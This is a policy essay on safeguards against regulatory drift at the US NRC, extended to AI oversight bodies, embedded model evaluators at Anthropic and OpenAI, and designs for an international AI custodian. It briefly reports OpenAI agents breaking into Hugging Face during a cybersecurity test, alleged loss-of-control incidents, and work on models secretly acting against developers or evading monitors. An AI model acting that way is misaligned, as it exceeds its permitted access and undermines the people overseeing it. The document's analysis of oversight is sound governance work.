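The White House said in May 2025 that its orders would not remove any commissioner. Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the commission's three Democrats, without giving a reason. Hanson's term ran until 2029. If all three Democrats had served out their terms, the first of their seats would have opened in June 2027, so the staggered terms would have delayed a Republican majority by two years. The dismissal ended the Democratic majority at once, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* a commissioner in Hanson's position has had little chance of winning the job back.

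Another order, from February 2025, requires independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House for review before they publish them. The commission would therefore find it hard to issue rules the president opposed.

Trump named Ho Nieh chairman in January 2026, and a month later the NRC announced a reorganisation that merges its licensing and inspection teams, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that Nieh stressed safety and the NRC's independence at the agency's annual conference, but defined success as "shovels in the ground". Measuring success by construction gives a regulator a reason to regret every licence it refuses.

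Experienced staff have been leaving the NRC at an unusual rate, and the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more posts in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that interns and fellows would replace the agency's most senior people. In EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, he says the NRC meets its new deadlines because applications have mostly arrived one at a time, and that it may struggle when several arrive together. Commissioner Douglas Weaver replied that the NRC was changing how it reviews applications, not just asking fewer people to work faster.

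### What the NRC had adopted by the deadline

| Change | Stage reached by 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Optional licensing route for advanced reactors | Final in March |
| Fewer environmental reviews of routine requests | In force since April |
| Reuse of test data from military and Energy Department reactors | Final in October |
| Time limits for contested hearings | Final; applies from 3 December |
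| Narrower role for the advisory committee | Due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December |
| Radiation protection rules | Proposed in July |
| Reactor licensing and oversight rules | Proposed in September |

The overhaul therefore missed its deadline. Nieh had told Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, that it would continue "well into next year".

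Not every change came from the order. National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026) traces the environmental rule to a proposal the NRC made in 2024, under the previous president. By contrast, ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes the test-data rule as the first major change to reactor regulation that the NRC completed under the order.

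The proposals may matter more than the finished rules. For decades the NRC has required companies to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. Campbell (2026) points out in *Navigating Nuclear* that the advanced-reactor rule already omits that phrase. The July proposal would replace the requirement with fixed thresholds for all licensees. The September proposal would rewrite the rules for licensing and overseeing reactors, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

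According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the NRC would no longer have to refer licence renewals to the advisory committee, and the committee would stop reviewing the agency's safety research every three years. The committee would also lose the right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days, the only part of its role that forced the commissioners to respond to an idea they had not asked for. The NRC expects to save about $390,000 a year. The committee's chairman supports the change. The committee has recently had nine members, so the new minimum of seven would not require immediate cuts.

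### A new mission or drift?

A regulator can drift towards excessive caution as well as leniency, and the reformers in effect accuse the NRC of being too cautious. One could test their claim by checking how often the later months of long reviews led to a safer design. If they rarely did, much of the delay was unnecessary.

Congress was entitled to demand more efficiency and did so openly in the ADVANCE Act, so that change was not drift. The president's order goes further. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it took up several of the Act's priorities but added stricter deadlines and left the NRC less discretion. The order also makes "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission, a step back towards the double role that Congress ended in 1974. A president cannot repeal the NRC's legal duty to protect public health and safety, and the order itself requires the NRC to follow the law.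 Publishing a looser radiation limit for comment is therefore an open change of policy, wise or not. It would be drift if the NRC approved a reactor with a serious safety question unresolved in order to meet the 18-month deadline.

The difference will not show up in accident records soon. If each of a hundred reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, the chance of ten years with no core damage at any of them is about 90%. Doubling the risk lowers that chance only to about 82%.

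In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to Nieh in which two senior Democrats, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, asked for baseline figures on safety, inspections and enforcement. They also asked what results would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed, and requested every staff dissent on the overhaul, along with management's replies. An outside team could also recheck randomly chosen approvals against the NRC's own risk standards, as GAO's engineers did for Davis-Besse, and check whether approvals cluster just before the deadline.

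### Shared points of failure

Nuclear engineers plan for common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several safety systems that seem independent. Institutional devices can fail in the same way. If six devices each have an independent 50% chance of missing a case of drift, all six will miss it only 1.6% of the time. But if four of them depend on one official, and there is a 20% chance that this official wants the drift and disables all four, the chance that all six fail quadruples to about 6%.

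Four of the NRC's six devices depend on the president. The president appoints the commissioners and the inspector general and, after the recent rulings, can probably dismiss any of them. The commissioners choose the advisory committee's members and write its rules, and managers under the chairman decide what happens to staff dissent. At Davis-Besse, the common weakness had been that everyone at headquarters relied on what the plant's inspectors had passed on.

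The four devices share a weakness, but they have not all failed. Crowell, a Democrat, criticised the staff losses in public and kept his seat. The inspector general's office is still at work. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) told Congress in the spring about its inquiry into an alleged departure from the NRC's goal for the risk of core damage, and in June it issued an audit of the agency's cybersecurity inspections. But a president who objected to any of this could probably stop it.

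The fees and the open-meeting rules are based on statutes, so dismissing officials does not directly weaken them. But they offer little resistance, because the companies that pay the fees mostly want faster decisions and a public meeting cannot block a vote.

The legal duty to publish proposed rules and consider comments has achieved more. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that after comments the NRC dropped a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers at hearings and a plan to make challengers argue their whole case before the NRC decided whether to hear it. Critics of the rule on test data feared it would lower safety standards, and the NRC added a section confirming that the standards still apply. These concessions were modest, but the commenters who won them do not work for the president and can sue if the NRC ignores their comments.

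The advisory committee also keeps the reviews that the NRC believes the law requires, because the commissioners can rewrite their own rules but only Congress can change a statute. The House has passed a bill that would make the committee's narrower role permanent.

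## The devices that AI oversight bodies have now

The NRC can refuse a licence, inspect a plant and fine its owner, and it has six devices meant to keep it strict. Most bodies that oversee advanced AI have weaker powers and fewer such devices.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, does similar work. Both rely on developers' consent for early access to models, and neither can stop a release.

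The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, helps enforce the AI Act, a binding law. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). A scientific panel of outside experts can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model.

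Two private bodies each oversee one company. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company but have the right to elect a majority of its directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of the OpenAI company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model.

| Device | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office and panel | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
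|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected funding | No; taxpayers, through a ministry | No; taxpayers, through yearly appropriations | Partly; the EU's multi-year budget | No; relies on Anthropic | Partly; owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Secure, staggered terms | No; ministers and senior officials choose its leaders | No; the Commerce Department chooses its leaders | No; the Commission chooses the head, and panel members for renewable two-year terms | Trustees choose their successors | Directors choose their successors |
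| Cooling-off periods | General civil service rules | General federal rules | General EU staff rules; panel members must be independent of AI developers | No published rule | No published rule |
| Scheduled peer review | No; Parliament and the state auditor can look into it | No; Congress and GAO can look into it | No; the Commission must evaluate the Office by August 2028 | No | No; two state attorneys general have oversight |
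| Sunset clause | No | No | No | No | No |
| Inspector general | No | The Commerce Department's | No; EU auditors and anti-fraud investigators cover it | No | No |
| Adversarial unit | Tests companies' models, not its own conclusions | The same | The panel can raise alerts about models | No | The committee can challenge the company |
| Published deliberations | No; research and some test results | No; some test results | No; guidance and codes of practice | No; its choices of directors | No; occasional statements |

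A developer can withhold its next model from the British and American institutes if it disliked their last report. Although developers pay the institutes nothing, this problem is much like that of a bank supervisor that could lose the bank that pays it the most. The AI Office has legal powers, so a developer can escape it only by giving up the European market. However, the Office must also encourage AI development in Europe, a conflict like the one at Japan's old nuclear regulator.

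The private bodies are close to important decisions, but they are also exposed to financial pressure. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, which could bring in shareholders who care less about its original mission. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of the company it oversees. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

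### New names and a dropped pledge

Both government institutes originally had "safety" in their names. In February 2025 the British government changed "safety" to "security" in its institute's name. Ministers wanted the institute to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept much of its technical work.

The American change went further. Prabhakar and colleagues report that in January 2025 the new administration revoked its predecessor's order on AI safety and called for removing barriers to AI development. That June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test for cyber and biological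 risks, but it would also assess foreign models and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

Elected governments entitled to set the institutes' missions announced both changes, so neither was drift. But the changes show how little protects these missions. Neither government needed a vote in its legislature, whereas only Congress can change the NRC's legal duties.

Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that pledge in a February 2026 revision. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic had written the policy itself, and it made the change openly by publishing the new version. But the pledge was supposed to restrain Anthropic when pausing became expensive, and Anthropic could remove it because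 pausing had become expensive.

Drift could more easily arise in how a company applies the thresholds that remain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, examined one such judgment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement over uncertain evidence doesn't show that Anthropic was lenient. Repeated disagreements in the same direction would be stronger evidence of leniency.

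### Three researchers and six days

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research jointly documented the incident, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

OpenAI controlled the assessors' visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from another organisation initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. By comparison, the IAEA had ten outside experts for its six-day review in Japan.

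The three researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. He also said the field lacked good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together. The team included these weaknesses in the findings it published in August.

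The investigation gave the public an account from someone other than OpenAI, but only after the break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside test, of a finished model shortly before release, could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. The paper adds that outsiders can't judge some risks from the model alone because those risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo, which also evaluates AI models, has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, but the argument fits the incident.

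### From approval to redaction

The limits on what evaluators may publish have changed quickly. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contract treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a review in which several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and let it read the models' raw reasoning. METR still needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information.

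On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and promised to embed outside evaluators in his company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-level access in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model design.

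Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator with these rights and this much access. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need the company's approval to publish.

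Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for a public authority that the bank cannot dismiss and that can order the bank to change. METR can only report what it finds, and no law prevents Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

### What METR could not publish

Anthropic invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up its research, and gave it test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. The company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

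METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot assume that another expert would have reached the same conclusions.

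Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them because details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

This is a better reason for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment, but the secrecy still weakens publication as a device. A second team with the same access could check the redacted evidence without making it public. Even with the gaps, the report raised concern about AI systems that build more powerful successors, and some people in the field called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

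### OpenAI's narrower pilot

On 16 November OpenAI named four research organisations as its first embedded assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will review the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
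|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Tools and systems comparable to those of internal risk teams, with stated exceptions | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and selected tests and transcripts |
| Which staff they can talk to | Any, as a colleague would, with the same exceptions | Pre-approved staff; others only if OpenAI is involved | Pre-approved researchers |
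| What they can publish | Their own reports, with redactions in narrow categories | Two reports, with possible redactions | One report, with possible redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Stage by early December 2026 | Access began in October | Four-month project agreed in November | Six-week project starting in early December |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers.

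The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators is that danger can arise before release. It also continues the confidentiality rule in OpenAI's 2025 contracts. The Foundation's safety committee will receive Transluce's full findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. This gives the committee information that doesn't come from the company's managers, though the public will have to trust the committee to act on it.

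Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable. The confirmation rule can keep Apollo from publishing an employee's mistake as fact. It also lets OpenAI learn what employees have been saying, which may discourage them from saying it.

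In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries CNBC reporting. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

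Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, but she objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. An evaluator who speaks only to approved staff could miss something like the corrosion report at Davis-Besse. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

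METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. If serious misbehaviour appeared in two of 20 training runs, an assessor who examined one run at random would have a 10% chance of seeing it, and one who examined five would have a 45% chance. The largest run may be the best single choice, but examining it would reveal little about the others.

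Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks the partners are credible, but he argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI has not openly withdrawn that pledge. It calls the pilot a first phase and has agreed with Transluce to plan a broader assessment in early 2027. If access stays narrow while the pledge stands, that will look much more like drift than Anthropic's published change of policy does.

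### Money and future business

In each of these programmes, the company chose its checker. OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer every outside assessor payment that did not depend on the result, though some declined it. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to serve as an embedded evaluator, Tom's Guide reports, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence, including not holding shares in the company, among the conditions for good evaluation. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but it could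 still lose future work if it wrote a harsh report.

Goodfire's position is more awkward because its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz considers its role close to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests its founders value their independence. But a possible purchase gives an evaluator the same kind of incentive that a future job gives a regulator, with much more money at stake. A cooling-off period for individual staff would not cover such a purchase.

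Nonprofits that refuse payment avoid this incentive but need donors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a workable business model. One solution would be a compulsory levy on developers, paid into a fund that chooses the evaluators.

### The accord, state audits and the courts

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. CNBC reported that the push for outside evaluators had not settled who would fund them, what they could see or whom they would report to.

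A company can therefore largely define its own compliance. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presents its pilot as support for its commitments under the accord. OpenAI could do this even though the pilot falls short of what Altman had promised two weeks before the signing. A week before the signing, OpenAI had published its own list of four areas and seven principles for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time to fix problems before publication. A delay with a firm limit makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit.

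Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. This would make it harder to satisfy the accord with a vague assessment, because readers could see which claims nobody had tested. Apollo also warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence development decisions. The published terms don't oblige either company to stop or change anything because of a finding.

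Illinois law will require annual audits from 2028, so a developer there will not be able to postpone a check indefinitely, though a year is a long interval for a company whose development speed has recently doubled. California's registry of auditors could make it easier to see who does this work and to exclude people with a poor record. Neither state's law had produced an audit by early December 2026. If developers hire and pay the auditors themselves, as listed companies do with their accountants, the auditors will still have a reason to please them. The value of the audits will also depend heavily on how much the auditors can see and publish.

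Governments can already compel AI companies to hand over evidence that evaluators can only request. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the AI companies, though its commissioners can now be fired at will by a president who has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Those claims remain unproven, but if the case goes ahead, California can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages that none of the assessors embedded at the company are allowed to read.

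## Fitting the devices to the custodians of an AI settlement

A judge can order OpenAI to hand over its internal messages, but no court can make the United States or China open a data centre to the other's inspectors. If states made a standing agreement on advanced AI, they would need a custodian to verify compliance, license what the agreement allows or warn of breaches. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) noted few attempts to draft concrete proposals. Since then, several writers have described such custodians in more detail.

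### Three proposed custodians

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Belfield expects its members to be American allies, probably without China. Under a companion agreement, members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to states that failed to meet the agency's standards.

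*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the most dangerous AI development, possibly for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. The draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern a technical body that carries out inspections.

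Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose a monitoring body without legal powers. It would search mainly public data for signs that AI systems were acting outside human control.

| | Belfield: agency | Scher and colleagues: technical body | Bollinger and colleagues: monitoring body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Not set out | Contributions from Council members, on a scale they set themselves | Mainly philanthropy, with caps per funder and region; some money from groups of states |
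| Terms of office | Not set out | The Director-General serves four years, renewable once; the Council can recall them | Not set out |
| Review | Not set out | A conference of all member states every three years | Not set out |
| Renewal | Not set out | Unlimited duration; a state can leave on 12 months' notice | Not set out |
| Disclosure | Test results go to partner governments and probably the public, with redactions | The United States and China receive everything; the Director-General may inform others if this may reduce the risk of extinction | General methods are public; details that could help an AI system avoid detection are restricted |

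Even in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the governance article does not specify what happens if a state refuses to pay, or if the Council cannot agree on a budget or a new Director-General. The draft also has no inspector general and no unit that tests the technical body's conclusions.

### How these custodians differ from other guardian bodies

An AI custodian would oversee very few firms. Belfield expects five to ten. Experts are also scarce, and most of them work for those firms. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred of them are essential to frontier work. A custodian with 200 technical researchers would need one for every 25 at the companies.

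Much of what inspectors need to see is secret, and an inspector from a rival state could take home the methods the settlement is meant to contain. These methods also change quickly. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After just over four years at that rate, developers could match a run of 10²⁴ operations, the banned level, with only 10²², the level below which runs need not be reported. Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research to prevent this.

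The nuclear regulators of Japan and the United States changed their practices after Fukushima and Davis-Besse. An AI custodian may not have the chance to change after a failure because, as Bollinger and colleagues warn, a loss of control might be irreversible.

Rival states would also be both the custodian's principals and subject to its oversight. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that states with a veto in the UN Security Council can shield themselves and their allies from penalties for nuclear violations. A custodian may have nobody to turn to for help against a powerful state, whereas a domestic regulator can sometimes turn to its legislature for help against a powerful firm.

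*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. Even with those measurements, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach only in June 2025, years after the violations. Belfield answers this kind of objection by arguing that frontier training needs enormous data centres and specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Such inspections work only as long as dangerous models need that many chips.

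Nobody has run a custodian of an AI settlement, so we can only infer from banking, nuclear safety and other fields how a device would perform in one.

### A levy, state contributions or an endowment

Suppose a custodian needs $200 million a year and raises it from five developers. The largest pays $100 million and the other four pay $25 million each. Evidence from bank supervision suggests that the largest payer is most dangerous if it can leave. Belfield's chip restrictions would make leaving harder, because a developer that moved to a state outside the scheme could not buy enough advanced chips there.

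A developer that can't leave can still stop the activity that the levy taxes. If the custodian charges for training runs and then orders the largest developer to stop training, the custodian loses half its income, and the other four developers would have to pay $50 million each to replace it. If all training stopped, the levy would raise nothing. A levy on the chips each company owns would provide steadier income, since companies would still use them to run existing models.

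Contributions from states do not necessarily spread the risk. If the United States and China each paid half, either could withhold $100 million, as much as the largest developer pays. Scher and colleagues also require the Council to adopt the budget by consensus, so a state that expected an embarrassing inspection could refuse to agree. The United Nations can suspend a member's vote in the General Assembly when it falls two years behind on its payments. A council of two could hardly do that, because the suspended state would probably leave. More payers would help. If the two rivals paid 30% each and twenty other states paid 2% each, either rival could withhold only $60 million.

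A custodian funded by an endowment has no payers to please, but the endowment would need to be $5 billion to produce $200 million a year at a 4% return after inflation. If the custodian's costs grew by 10% a year, the money would run out after about 16 years.

| | Levy on five developers | Two states paying equally | Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payer's share | 50% | 50% | None |
| When that income stops | The developer leaves, or the custodian halts the activity that the levy taxes | The state refuses to pay or blocks the budget | When the capital runs out |
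| Can income grow with the workload? | Yes, if the levy follows the number of chips | Only if both states agree | Only through better returns or new gifts |
| Money needed at the start | Little | Little | $5 billion |

An endowment suits a small monitoring body better. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that the one they propose would need about $50 million for its first two or three years, or $17 million to $25 million a year. An endowment of roughly $420 million to $625 million could support that indefinitely. They prefer philanthropy because it can be independent of AI companies and governments, but they acknowledge that donors are not democratically accountable, can change priorities and are concentrated in the United States and Britain. An endowment would solve only the problem of changing priorities. Bollinger and colleagues would also accept computing power and seconded staff from AI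 companies under explicit agreements. This is risky because a company could withdraw them after a critical report.

A levy on chips, backed by a guarantee from many states, seems the safest way to fund an inspectorate. The experience of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests that payments should be automatic, and that last year's budget should continue if the members cannot agree on a new one. A reserve of $400 million, or two years' spending, would cover the loss of half the custodian's income for four years. The reserve needs to be larger than a domestic agency's because there may be no court that can order a state to pay.

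### A nine-seat board shared by rival states

Suppose a custodian has a nine-member board with staggered nine-year terms, so one seat opens each year. An American-led bloc, a Chinese-led bloc and uncommitted states hold three seats each, and the seats open in rotation among the three groups. A majority is five votes.

If any state could win any vacant seat, a bloc that won every vacancy would gain a majority within three years. It already has three members and needs two more, and two of every three vacancies would be for seats held by others.

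If each group permanently owns its three seats, neither bloc can take a seat from the other. A bloc would instead have to control two of the uncommitted seats, and only one of those opens every three years. A bloc that could dictate those appointments, for example by threatening to cut off aid, would need up to six years to fill both.

These waits hold only if members serve full terms and vote independently of their governments. Resignations shortened such waits on American commissions, and a government could just as easily recall its delegate. A treaty can forbid recall, but the government would still control the delegate's later career. The evidence from central banks is also less reassuring here than it looks, because legal independence seems to work best where governments respect their own laws. Long terms would therefore probably protect the rivals' own delegates less well than experts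 drawn from uncommitted states.

The effect of a boycott depends on the voting rule. The table shows how many uncommitted members the American-led bloc would need to pass a decision against the Chinese-led bloc's wishes.

| Rule | If everyone attends | If the Chinese-led bloc boycotts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of members present | 2 | 1 |
| Five votes, however many attend | 2 | 2 |
| Six votes, however many attend | 3 | 3 |
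| Seven members must attend, then a majority of those present | 2 | No decision is possible |

If a majority of those present is enough to pass a decision, a boycott helps the rival bloc. A high attendance requirement lets a bloc block decisions by staying away. If a decision needs a fixed number of votes, staying away has the same effect as voting no, so a bloc gains nothing by it. Five votes would suit routine decisions, and loosening a safety limit could require six. Scheduled inspections should need no vote.

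The Council that Scher and colleagues propose is much easier to paralyse, because it has only two members and decides by consensus. Either state could block an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, since these "challenge inspections" need the Council's consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether the rule would survive a serious dispute.

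If recall requires both member states to agree, consensus protects the Director-General from removal by one angry state. But reappointment after four years would also require both to agree, which gives the Director-General a reason to avoid offending either as the first term ends. A single eight-year term would allow the same maximum service without that pressure, and a deputy could take over automatically if the states could not agree on a successor.

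### Inspectors from both sides

A global custodian would have no peers to review it. Officials from nuclear or chemical weapons inspectorates could examine its procedures but not most of its technical judgements. The conference that Scher and colleagues propose holding every three years is a weaker substitute, because the Council convenes it and the participants are the states that the custodian oversees.

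Second examiners fit much better. Under the draft, training runs between the two limits need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, both of whom must be at the site. Because either can refuse, a lenient inspector could not undo a strict one's work in the way that state bank examiners did. Requiring both approvals would cause delays. If each side independently blocked 10% of harmless runs, developers would have to postpone or change 19% of them.

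An inspector might also refuse approval just to slow down a rival country's companies. A fair rule would require the inspector to give technical reasons in writing, and would then require inspectors from uncommitted states to decide within days. The run should wait for their decision.

For routine visits, the custodian could use teams that include inspectors from both rivals and from other states, and assign them to sites at random. Because different teams would inspect the same site over time, the custodian could measure how lenient each team was, as researchers did in banking. Each team would have to take its own measurements. No team should consist entirely of the host's nationals or allies, since bank examiners tended to protect their local economies and governments have judged their partners' human rights records leniently.

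Scher and colleagues would let the inspected state approve the team for a challenge inspection, which would allow it to reject the most capable inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of inspectors states had already approved, which would help if a state could not remove a name once an inspection was under way.

Secrecy limits what any team can examine. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. He suggests that inspectors could check randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with their monitoring features. If a company had tampered with 1% of its chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Inspectors would not need to see what the chips were computing, but they also would not learn whether an authorised computation was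 dangerous.

The case for long cooling-off periods depends on the type of settlement. If companies can still develop advanced AI under licence, they will offer former inspectors lucrative jobs. Bollinger and colleagues already expect a monitoring body to compete with AI companies' salaries, so a long ban could deter many of the few qualified candidates. The American evidence suggests that such a ban would do little to make inspectors less lenient.

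If the settlement halts frontier development, such jobs will be scarcer and more experts will be looking for work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful employment. A custodian could hire AI researchers for the same reason, though some of them would hope for the halt to end.

An inspector on loan from a government has a reason to please it, because the inspector will work for it again when the loan ends. Staff at Japan's old nuclear regulator also had a future employer to please. A ban on later jobs in industry would not address this, but long contracts and a pension from the custodian would make inspectors less dependent on their home governments.

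### Testing the custodian before a real breach

An adversarial unit could give a custodian a frequent measure of success, which most guardian bodies lack. With the states' consent, the unit could hide small groups of chips, falsify a shipping record or attempt an unreported but harmless training run. If the custodian found 12 of 20 hidden clusters, its true detection rate would probably be between 36% and 81%. That range is wide, but it is more informative than ten years without a known breach.

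The American airport tests suggest that test results should go to somebody outside the custodian. Bollinger and colleagues want similar tests of whether an AI system could evade their monitoring. The testing unit would have to vary its methods, because inspectors could learn to find the testers' hiding places without getting better at finding the places a government would use.

An inspector general could receive the test results and investigate complaints that inspectors had ignored evidence. The rivalry between the two states would make it harder for either to suppress bad findings, because each wants to know whether the custodian is favouring the other.

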